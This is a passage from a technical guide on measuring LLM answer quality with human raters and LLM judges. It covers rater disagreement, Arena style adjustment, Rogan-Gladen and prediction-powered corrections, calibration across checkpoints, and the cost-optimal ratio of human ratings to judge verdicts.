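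The way a team combines several experts' verdicts affects how closely an LLM judge appears to agree with them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a very weak test, because when experts split on a pass/fail question, either verdict will match one of them.

LLM judges often agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional questions, the best judge had an average kappa of 0.605 with two experts, compared with 0.589 between the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, and experts agreed with each other on 58%, though there were only ten pairs of reports.

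Arnal and colleagues also found that the judge agreed with individual experts more than two experts agreed with each other, but they argued that this was misleading. They compared rankings of the six models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts, depending on the grading method, and 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and individual experts. The judge exaggerated the differences between models, with average scores from 2.72 to 4.54, compared with 3.04 to 4.14 for the experts. They attributed the judge's higher correlation to this wider spread.

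That explanation is doubtful, because τ depends only on order, which stretching a scale doesn't change. A more likely reason is that each expert's ranking reflects some personal taste and some error. Comparing two experts brings in both people's quirks, while comparing an expert with a steady judge brings in only one person's. The judge may therefore be closer to the experts' shared view than a typical expert is. It could also do this by ranking the generally stronger models higher on every question and missing the cases where a weaker one did better. Either way, its exaggerated scores would be a poor basis for a fixed release standard.

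Husain and Shankar recommend that raters label the same answers independently and then discuss the ones they disagree on. If the rubric was unclear, the team adds a rule or an example and relabels the affected answers. If the raters still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason. Having raters write a criticism before they choose a label also helps. The evaluation company Atla reports in *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* that annotators often wrote similar criticisms even when their labels differed.

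Reviewers will sometimes disagree however clear the rubric is. Two experienced members of the shop's staff may agree on every fact in a reply and still differ on whether one apology is enough. Customers probably differ too, and forcing a consensus would hide that. For matters of taste, the team should keep the individual votes and report the split. The refund deadline is a matter of fact, so the team should look it up in the policy instead of voting on it.

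### Adjusting people's votes for style

People have some of the same bias toward long, well-formatted answers as LLM judges, so a ranking based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena's, can reflect style as well as substance.

Arena adjusts for style with a regression like the one for length-controlled AlpacaEval, but applies it to human votes and to several features at once:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄,

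where p is the probability that model A wins, β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is a difference in style and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Arena divides each difference by the two answers' total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 20/60, or 0.33, between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

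When Arena introduced the adjustment in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Of the factors included in the adjustment, length had by far the largest effect.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to the factors its ranking adjusts for, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each model's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Length still mattered a great deal, with a coefficient of 0.238 compared with 0.029 for headings in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an earlier copy of the same article. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking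 that also adjusts for loading time. A team can avoid needing that adjustment by showing reviewers stored answers.

Like the length adjustment for judges, these adjustments can remove credit for real quality, so the shop should look at both the raw and the adjusted win rate. If a checkpoint leads only before the adjustment, reviewers can read a sample of its wins to see whether the extra words gave customers useful information.

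Even a very large number of votes may not settle a close contest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model ranked first in an arena. They searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so random losses would matter much less, but the result shows how small the gap between leading models can be.

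### Fatigue, facts and borrowed verdicts

Careful review is slow; grading the six answers to one EuroExec question took about five hours. In a long session, a reviewer who has seen the same refund reply 40 times may stop checking it against the help page. If the new checkpoint's answers always come last, they will get the least attention, so each reviewer should see the answers in a different random order.

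Teams can check reviewers' attention by mixing in answers with known verdicts and by repeating some answers later. In the Polish exam study, each of six experts rated 200 answers, including 15 control items, and the researchers removed one expert whose ratings of the controls were out of line with the others'. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of clinical answers, used repeated ratings to measure how often experts agreed with themselves.

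Lay raters can be particularly poor at checking facts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries on several criteria, including consistency, or whether the summary's facts match the source. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On consistency, the crowdworkers' median rating had an alpha of −0.35 with the experts, while the judge Gemma 3 reached 0.65. Showing the relevant passage next to the reply makes checking easier for reviewers, who have little reason to look for it themselves when a reply confidently states that "the money will be in your account within 5 days".

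Annotators can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own, so the team pays $5 for a verdict it could have bought for a cent. This does more harm in a calibration set, because the judge will appear to agree with people when it is agreeing with another LLM. Control items that the judge gets wrong and a careful reader gets right, such as the kettle reply, can help expose this.

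### Choosing raters and how many to use

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies have one domain expert set the standard. They advise strongly against outsourcing the open-ended reading, because an outside annotator doesn't know the product and the team learns less from the faults. One person's standard is consistent but may be too harsh or too lenient. This matters less when comparing versions if the same person rates them all. In EuroExec, the ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient ranked the models in nearly the same order.

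Averaging ratings from several people makes the score for each answer more repeatable. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Chi and colleagues measured r = 0.08 for lay ratings of endorsement, so an average of three raters has a reliability of only 0.21, and reaching 0.7 would take 27 raters. Even then, the average would reflect the lay view of endorsement, which may differ from the clinical one.

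With a fixed number of ratings, rating more answers gives a more precise estimate of a checkpoint's pass rate than rating the same answers twice. Suppose the shop can collect 200 ratings, the pass rate is 70% and two raters' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5. If reviewers rate 200 answers once each, the standard error is √(0.21/200), or 3.2 percentage points. If they rate 100 answers twice each, the variance of each answer's average rating is 0.21 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.1575, and the standard error is √(0.1575/100), or 4.0 points. A sensible compromise is to have one person rate most of the answers and two people independently rate about 50, which is enough for a rough measure of agreement. Extra ratings are more useful when the verdict on a single answer matters, such as when a suspected critical error could block a release.

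### How many transcripts to read

Husain and Shankar advise reading at least 30 conversations before asking an AI agent for help, and about 100 in total. The reviewer should note at least the first fault in each conversation, since early mistakes often cause later ones, and should include faults that aren't the model's, such as a missing tracking link. The agent can then search for similar cases, but a person should accept or reject each suggestion. Reviewing should continue until new conversations stop adding or changing fault categories, which qualitative researchers call saturation.

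The two authors base the figures of 30 and 100 on their experience of consulting and teaching, and describe their advice as opinions about what usually works. They offer no experiment showing that 100 is enough. Probability gives a rough check. If a fault occurs in a share q of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random conversations is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 30 | Chance of seeing it in 100 |
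|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | More than 99.9% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% |

Reading one hundred conversations is enough to find most common faults, but a reader can stop finding new kinds of fault and still have missed a rare, serious one. A varied sample makes rare faults easier to find if they occur in unusual conversations.

AI tools are getting better at finding faults, but they still need supervision. Atla's LLM judge was better at locating errors than at explaining them. Atla's experts agreed with 88.5% of the error locations it flagged and 64.3% of its criticisms. Husain (2026), in *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, tried an Anthropic tool on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant and found it better at discovering faults in one go than other automated approaches. But the tool recommended building a test for call transfers before anyone had read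 the conversations and could know whether transfers were a problem worth testing.

To look for rare faults, a team can search for warning signs such as repeated attempts, very long conversations or refund replies that mention a number of days. It should also include some random conversations in every batch, because a search finds only the kinds of fault somebody has already thought of. The team should estimate how common a fault is from the random conversations alone, since the others were chosen because they looked likely to contain one.

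## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Reviewers can rate only a small share of the shop's answers. If the judge grades the same answers, the team can measure the judge's errors and correct its pass rate on the rest. The answers that both the reviewers and the judge rate are called the calibration set.

### How a judge's errors distort the pass rate

A judge's pass rate counts good answers that it rightly passes and bad answers that it wrongly passes. If θ is the true share of good answers, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, the expected pass rate is

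p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 60% of a model's answers are good, this judge passes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%. If a better checkpoint raises the true share to 65%, the judge passes 69%. Both figures are too high, and the true gain of 5 points appears as only 3. The measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.6 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

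This judge overstates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. For example, if 95% of a model's answers are good, the judge passes only 87%.

The judge's error rates can also differ between checkpoints, which, unlike shrinkage alone, can make it rank them incorrectly. Suppose a new checkpoint writes more confidently, so the judge misses more of its bad answers and specificity falls to 0.6. If 60% of the answers are still good, the judge now passes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. The pass rate has risen 4 points with no improvement in the answers, while a real gain of 5 points raised it by only 3.

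### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With a pass rate of 66%, Lee's judge gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 60%, as it should.

The shop's own judge has the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 0.6, so its J is 0.5. Suppose the 200 answers in its calibration set (140 good and 60 bad) all came from one checkpoint, and the judge passes 77% of that checkpoint's other 1,800 answers. The corrected estimate is (0.77 + 0.6 − 1)/0.5 = 74%.

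The confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in the pass rate and in both error rates:

SE = (1/J) × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁),

where n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. For the shop, the standard error is 5.4 points and the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 85%. The calibration set contributes 86% of the variance, so grading more answers with the judge would barely narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary right verdict and one wrong one to each error-rate count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. When they tested it on Chatbot Arena data for six models, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

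In one of the paper's examples, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, an interval under 10 points wide required about 200 calibration examples. Most teams would need more, because the raw pass rate in that example was 30%, the rate this judge would produce if every answer were bad. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, and the interval is narrower because the part below zero is cut off. For a model with 70% good answers, the formula above requires about 540 examples for a 10-point interval, split equally between good and bad, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Without a judge, people would need to rate only about 320 answers to get the same width.

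A team with a mediocre judge can therefore do better by averaging the human ratings alone than by using this correction. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is worthwhile. If half of the answers are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%. If 70% of the answers are good, the requirement rises to about 87%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval.

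### Predicting the human rating

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It treats the judge's output as a prediction of the human rating, averages the predictions over all answers, and then adds the average error on the answers that people rated:

estimate = average of f (all answers) + average of (Y − f) (rated answers),

where f is the predicted rating and Y the actual one. If the rated answers are a random sample, their average error is a fair estimate of the average error everywhere. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

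The simplest prediction of a human label is the judge's verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge passed 75% of the shop's 200 rated answers and people accepted 70%, so the average error, human minus judge, is −5 points. The judge passed 77% of the other 1,800 answers, so the estimated acceptance rate is 77 − 5 = 72%.

The calibration set also allows better predictions. People accepted 126 of the 150 answers that the judge passed, or 84%, and 14 of the 50 that it failed, or 28%, so the program can predict 0.84 for every pass and 0.28 for every fail. The judge passed 76.8% of all 2,000 answers, so the average prediction is 0.768 × 0.84 + 0.232 × 0.28 = 71%. The average error on the rated answers is zero here because the predictions come from those same answers, but it generally isn't zero when they come from an older checkpoint's ratings. Statisticians call estimators of this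 form doubly robust because they remain accurate if either the predictions or the assumed chances of rating each answer are right.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human ratings alone | 70% | 3.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 74% | 5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, raw verdicts | 72% | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, fitted predictions | 71% | 2.8 points |

The judge passed 2 percentage points more of the unrated answers than of the rated ones, and each method converts that gap into a different gap in the share of good answers. Rogan-Gladen divides it by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which gives 4 points. Using raw verdicts gives 2 points. Using fitted predictions gives about 1, because an answer that passes is only 56 points more likely to be good than one that fails. The estimate from fitted predictions is as precise as one from about 270 human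 ratings alone, which is a reasonable return on $20 of judge verdicts.

### Which correction is more precise

The same ordering holds in general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, provided the calibration set comes from the same population as the other answers. Fitted predictions do at least as well as raw verdicts. For pass/fail ratings, using them is equivalent to PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that adjusts the judge's weight, and no other standard estimator has a smaller variance.

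Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used about 10% of the votes for calibration and tried GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For several model-judge pairs, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. However, the 41 to 49 calibration votes alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide. The judges' J values, between 0.14 and 0.46, were too low for their scores to add much to even a few dozen human votes.

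A judge that gives graded scores can help more, because converting them to pass or fail discards information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with a method that predicts the rating from the full score. On 9,999 preference pairs, the full-score method's confidence intervals were ±1.5 points, compared with ±13.6 for Rogan-Gladen, and both methods had close to 95% coverage.

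When human labels are very scarce, it can be worth accepting some bias to reduce variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to 30% with answers also grouped by the judge's confidence. For win rates and rankings, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the prediction-and-error approach to pairwise votes, including ties.

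### When the share of good answers changes

Rogan-Gladen's one real advantage is that it stays accurate when a team reuses an old calibration set on a model with a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

Suppose the shop's next checkpoint gives 85% good answers. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 82.5% of them, and Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates gives (0.825 + 0.6 − 1)/0.5 = 85%. Subtracting the old error of 5 points gives 77.5%, and using the old predictions of 0.84 for passed answers and 0.28 for failed ones gives 74%. Those predictions are now too low because a passed answer is more likely to be good when more of the answers are good. For the new checkpoint, 93% of passed answers are good, up from 84%.

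Lee and colleagues chose Rogan-Gladen for this reason, and Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the advantage in a test of their own method. About 51% of the labels in their test data were positive. Their method's estimate was 14 points too low when 30% of the calibration labels were positive, and 14 points too high when 70% were. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points throughout.

This advantage matters only if the team reuses old labels. With fresh ratings from the checkpoint under test, prediction-powered inference is accurate and more precise. If the new checkpoint also changes the judge's error rates, reusing old labels can give misleading results with either method.

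### Carrying a correction to the next checkpoint

Fine-tuning is meant to change how a model writes, so it can easily change which mistakes the judge makes. In the earlier example, the judge's specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.6 and the raw pass rate rose from 66% to 70%, although the share of good answers stayed at 60%. Correcting the 70% with the old error rates gives (0.70 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 66.7%, so the correction increases the false gain from 4 points to 6.7.

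*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that if changes in the judge's error rates shift the new version's measured pass rate by δ, a Rogan-Gladen correction using the old version's error rates is wrong by δ/J, where J is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction removes the shrinkage that judge errors cause in the gap between versions, but it magnifies this shift, so it does more harm than good when two versions are close in quality.

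Li compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software bugs, where automated tests showed whether each repair worked. Applying the old version's correction to the new one increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the increase was noise, which dividing by J also magnifies.

The judges also accepted a larger share of failed repairs from more capable agents, even on the same bugs. Li found the same pattern in a second coding agent, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance. More capable agents probably make more convincing mistakes. If fine-tuning has a similar effect, the judge's specificity will fall during training and later checkpoints will look better than they are. The effect may be smaller between checkpoints of one training run than between the agent versions Li compared, many of which used different underlying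 models.

Regrading a fixed set of old answers can show that the judge has changed, and *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes monitoring of this kind. But the set doesn't include the new checkpoint's answers, so regrading it won't detect any scoring errors that those answers cause.

### Shared and separate calibration

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) tested what happens when two models share one calibration set. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and maths questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The figures below are Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

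| Method | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma judge | Maths, Mistral judge | Maths, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but raw scores and shared calibration both put it behind, with confidence intervals for the difference entirely below zero. The judges graded Gemma 3's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. For example, Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to each model avoided a confident wrong result, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or more. Applying PPI++ separately correctly put Gemma 3 ahead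 but overstated its lead.

The maths results are more worrying for a team choosing between checkpoints that perform similarly. The two models were practically tied, and the difference in J between them was not statistically significant for either judge, yet shared calibration gave Qwen a statistically significant lead. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration set.

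Using PPI++ with a shared calibration set wouldn't help. Fiedler shows that keeping PPI++ unbiased for both models would require weighting the judge's scores by 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Calibrating PPI++ on separate labels for each model did help. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, it came much closer to the truth in all four comparisons.

### Auditing the correction on each model

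If separate calibration is too expensive, the team can reuse a correction but check it on each new model. Landesberg and Narayan built Causal Judge Evaluation around such a check. Their main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five models: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to give confusing, unhelpful answers.

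GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, not people, gave the expensive "oracle" ratings. The experiment therefore shows how well a cheap LLM judge can stand in for one that costs 16 times as much. It can't show whether either model agrees with people, and it wouldn't detect any bias that the two OpenAI models share.

The method has four steps:

1. Collect oracle ratings for a sample of the first model's answers and fit a curve from the judge's score to the oracle's. The curve can never fall as the judge's score rises. The recommended version also uses the length of the answer, to correct for length bias.
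2. Apply the curve to all of a model's answers and average the results.
3. Add the average error on answers with oracle ratings, predicting each from a curve fitted without it.
4. Repeat the calculation on thousands of resampled datasets, refitting the curve each time, to get a confidence interval.

Confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the oracle's average in 50 repetitions, while the full method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Refitting the curve was essential, because intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the average only 15% to 52% of the time. Correction improved ranking much less, raising the share of model pairs in the right order from 90.9% to 94.4%. A team that only needs to eliminate weak checkpoints therefore has less to gain from correction than one that has to meet an absolute release standard.

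The audit uses a small sample of oracle ratings for each new model to test whether the curve's average error is zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 ratings per model. The curve fitted on the first model passed this test for three of the other four models. For the unhelpful model, the average error was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the corrected judge scores were far too high. The model still ranked last, but its absolute score was unreliable. When a model fails the audit, the team should fit a new curve for it or report no score.

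A deliberately bad model is an easy case, and two checkpoints of a support assistant would differ much less. If the shop audited 100 pass/fail ratings from a new checkpoint, the standard error would be about 3.9 points. The audit would have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 11 points but would often miss one of 5 points. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a judge that has become too lenient on refunds and too strict on apologies could pass the audit. Important topics are therefore worth checking separately.

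### What new labels can and cannot replace

Even a few labels from the new setting can be more useful than a correction from the old one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studied judges that report the probability that an answer is correct, and tested corrections fitted on one kind of task on another, using eight kinds in all. A correction fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, while a simpler one fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. The paper also proved that labels from the old task and unlabelled answers from the new one can't guarantee an accurate correction without further assumptions. The labels came from fixed rules rather than people, and each test set had only 24 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

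Old data can still help when combined with new labels. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) combines human comparisons with old and new judge comparisons. In simulations with 150 human comparisons involving the new model, the combination was more precise than human comparisons alone. Treating human and judge votes as interchangeable gave biased results. Adding judge votes had diminishing returns because the number of human votes limited precision.

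At $5 a rating, 200 ratings for each of the shop's 12 checkpoints would cost $12,000, so it makes sense to calibrate the judge separately only for the finalists. Reviewers should rate both finalists' answers to the same requests. The judge may add little at this stage. In Li's paired comparisons with 80 labelled tasks, using a judge narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%. Two versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to detect.

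### Drawing the calibration set

These corrections assume that the rated answers represent the ones the team wants to score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds the assumption that neither the judge nor the raters change between calibration and use, and describes such changes as the main reason corrections fail in production. Ratings that the team used to improve the judge's prompt are also unsuitable for these corrections, because the judge will probably agree with them more than with new ones.

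The team can have reviewers rate a larger share of some kinds of answer than others, if it weights the ratings by how common each kind is. Suppose 400 of the shop's 2,000 answers concern refunds, and reviewers rate 100 of those and 100 of the other 1,600. Each rated refund answer then represents 4 answers, and each of the others represents 16. If the judge overstates quality by 15 points on refunds and 2.5 points elsewhere, its weighted average error is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 points. Without the weights, the average would be 8.75, and the team would subtract almost 4 points too many from the judge's score.

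## How many human ratings to buy for each judge verdict

The shop bought 200 human ratings for $1,000 and 2,000 judge verdicts for $20. Whether that was a sensible split depends on the price of each and on how well the judge predicts the human ratings.

### The cheapest ratio

Suppose the judge grades N answers and people rate a random n of them. Rearranging the sample-size formula that Kim published in May 2026 gives the variance of the combined estimate:

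variance = σ²[ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n].

The variance of a single human rating is σ², which equals p(1 − p) for pass/fail ratings with pass rate p, and ρ² is the share of that variance that the judge's scores predict. More judge verdicts reduce only the uncertainty that comes from this predictable share, so reducing the rest requires people to rate more answers.

Kim leaves out the price of a verdict, but the cheapest mix follows from the formula. Let a verdict cost c_J and a human rating c_H. An extra dollar spent on verdicts lowers the variance by about σ²ρ²/(c_J N²), and an extra dollar spent on ratings lowers it by about σ²(1 − ρ²)/(c_H n²). If one of these were larger, the team could gain by moving money towards it. At the cheapest mix they are equal, so

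n/N = √(((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (c_J/c_H)).

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) had already proved a more general version, which uses the judge's average squared error in place of (1 − ρ²)σ². The two quantities agree when the team first converts the judge's scores into fitted predictions of the human rating, as in the previous section.

At the shop's prices, a judge verdict costs $0.01 and a human rating costs $5, so c_J/c_H is 0.002. For a judge with ρ² = 0.5, the cheapest ratio of ratings to verdicts is √0.002 ≈ 0.045, or one human rating for every 22 verdicts. With 2,000 requests, the shop needs 89 ratings and spends $465 in total. The estimate is as precise as one from about 170 human ratings alone, which would cost $850.

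The shop's current judge is weaker, with a ρ² of 0.28 on the 200 rated answers, which makes 143 the cheapest number of ratings. The shop bought somewhat more than that, but not wastefully many. Using the judge's raw verdicts instead of fitted predictions would raise the cheapest number to 276, because the raw verdicts have a squared error of 0.19, barely below the ratings' variance of 0.21.

The table gives the cheapest number of ratings to go with 2,000 verdicts at a cent each. The last two columns assume $5 ratings.

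| ρ² | Ratings at $0.50 | Ratings at $5 | Ratings at $50 | Equivalent ratings alone | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 566 | 179 | 57 | 219 | 16% |
| 0.28 | 454 | 143 | 45 | 193 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 283 | 89 | 28 | 170 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 185 | 59 | 19 | 184 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 94 | 30 | 9 | 264 | 87% |

Because of the square root, a tenfold rise in the price of a rating cuts the number of ratings only about threefold.

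### A good ratio can still be too small a sample

The formula divides a budget efficiently but doesn't show whether the budget is large enough. With 89 ratings, 2,000 verdicts and ρ² = 0.5, a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. That might be enough to reject a very bad checkpoint, but not to distinguish 60% from 65%. For a team paying $50 a rating, the most cost-effective ratio gives 28 ratings and a margin of ±13 points.

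A margin of ±3 points would take about 1,020 ratings and cost $5,120 with human ratings alone. With the ρ² = 0.5 judge and an unlimited supply of requests, the cheapest mix is 535 ratings and about 12,000 verdicts, for $2,800. But the shop has only 2,000 requests. Once the judge has graded them all, the shop can improve the estimate only by buying ratings. It needs 689, for a total cost of about $3,470. The right ratio for the shop is therefore about one rating for every three verdicts, compared with one for every 22 if requests were unlimited.

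The ratio also doesn't need to be exact. At the shop's prices and ρ² = 0.5, rating 1% of the answers instead of 4.5% raises the cost of a given precision by 11%, and rating 25% raises it by 15%, as long as there are enough requests. Getting the ratio wrong by a factor of five therefore adds little to the cost, but buying only a fifth of the ratings needed roughly doubles the margin of error.

Kim instead starts with a target precision and calculates how many ratings are needed to reach it. Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has a judge with ρ² = 0.7. With 2,000 verdicts, it needs 65 ratings. If it can afford 100 ratings, 400 verdicts are enough. The team needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 ratings however many verdicts it collects, so going beyond 2,000 verdicts would save at most five ratings.

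Extra verdicts from a poor judge are almost worthless. When ρ² = 0.1, matching 100 human ratings alone takes 95 ratings with 200 verdicts, or 92 with 400. When ρ² = 0.8, it takes 33 ratings with 200 verdicts, or 25 with 400.

### How good the judge has to be

A team has to estimate ρ² before it can use any of this, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If a pilot of 50 ratings gives an estimate of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7, by the usual approximation for a correlation. Overestimating ρ² is the more dangerous mistake. If the team in Kim's example buys 65 ratings because it believes ρ² is 0.7, but the true value is 0.5, it gets the precision of 126 ratings instead of the 200 it expected. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or repeating the calculation over a plausible range.

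For pass/fail verdicts, squaring Cohen's kappa gives a close estimate of ρ² when the judge and the reviewers pass similar shares of answers. The shop's kappa of 0.53 gives a ρ² of 0.28. A kappa of 0.6, which many teams would consider good, gives only about 0.4.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends aiming for at least that level. In simulations with 1,000 judge verdicts, a judge with ρ² = 0.4 made the human ratings as informative, on average, as about 1.5 times as many ratings without a judge. At ρ² = 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%, and Arawjo advises dropping any judge below 0.2.

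Kim argues that even a modest ρ² reduces the number of human reviews. On the price of verdicts alone, Kim is right when verdicts are cheap enough. If 500 verdicts cost as much as one rating, a judge saves money once ρ² exceeds about 0.01, but if a verdict costs a sixteenth as much as a rating, the judge needs a ρ² of about 0.22 to break even. Even at the 500-to-1 ratio, a ρ² of 0.1 saves only 7%, or $70 on $1,000 of ratings, which wouldn't cover an afternoon spent writing and checking the judge's prompt. A team may as well use a weak judge it already has, but building one isn't worthwhile.

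*The RAT* (2026) reports a judge that added little to an evaluation of assistants that retrieve documents before answering. The evaluation used 200 human-annotated samples and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge recognised most good answers but also passed many bad ones, and even a large number of its verdicts could not replace a modest amount of human annotation.

Some human ratings are still necessary even when the judge's agreement with humans is excellent. In Arawjo's simulations, using the raw scores of a biased pass/fail judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Measuring and correcting that bias requires human ratings of the versions being compared.

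Disagreement between raters also limits ρ². In an earlier example, the verdicts of two of the shop's raters had a correlation of 0.5. Even a judge that perfectly predicted everything the two raters had in common would reach a ρ² of only 0.5 with either one's verdicts, because the rest of each verdict is personal taste or error. If this disagreement is the main limit, the shop could gain more by clarifying its rating criteria than by paying for a better judge. Arawjo recommends combining people and judges only when people would agree substantially with each other.

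When a team wants to estimate the difference between two checkpoints, the relevant ρ² is the one for per-request differences, which is often much lower. Li's coding-agent comparisons, where the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%, correspond to a ρ² of just over 0.1.

### The square-root rule and shared calibration

Landesberg and Narayan derived a similar rule for Causal Judge Evaluation. They split the variance into an evaluation part, which shrinks with the number of judge scores, and a calibration part, which shrinks with the number of expensive labels. The cheapest ratio of labels to scores is

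√(c_J/c_H) × √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval),

where σ²_cal and σ²_eval are the two parts' variances per observation. With fitted predictions they are (1 − ρ²)σ² and ρ²σ², and the rule becomes the formula above.

By this rule, the paper's own experiment used too few human labels. With 1,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance. A judge score cost about 6.4% as much as a human label, and the most cost-effective share of answers to label was about 17%. For the same money, scoring about 490 prompts and labelling 83 of them would have reduced the standard error by about 13%. The 5% share was chosen to save money, and it was enough for ranking models. With 5,000 prompts, it put 99% of model pairs in the right order.

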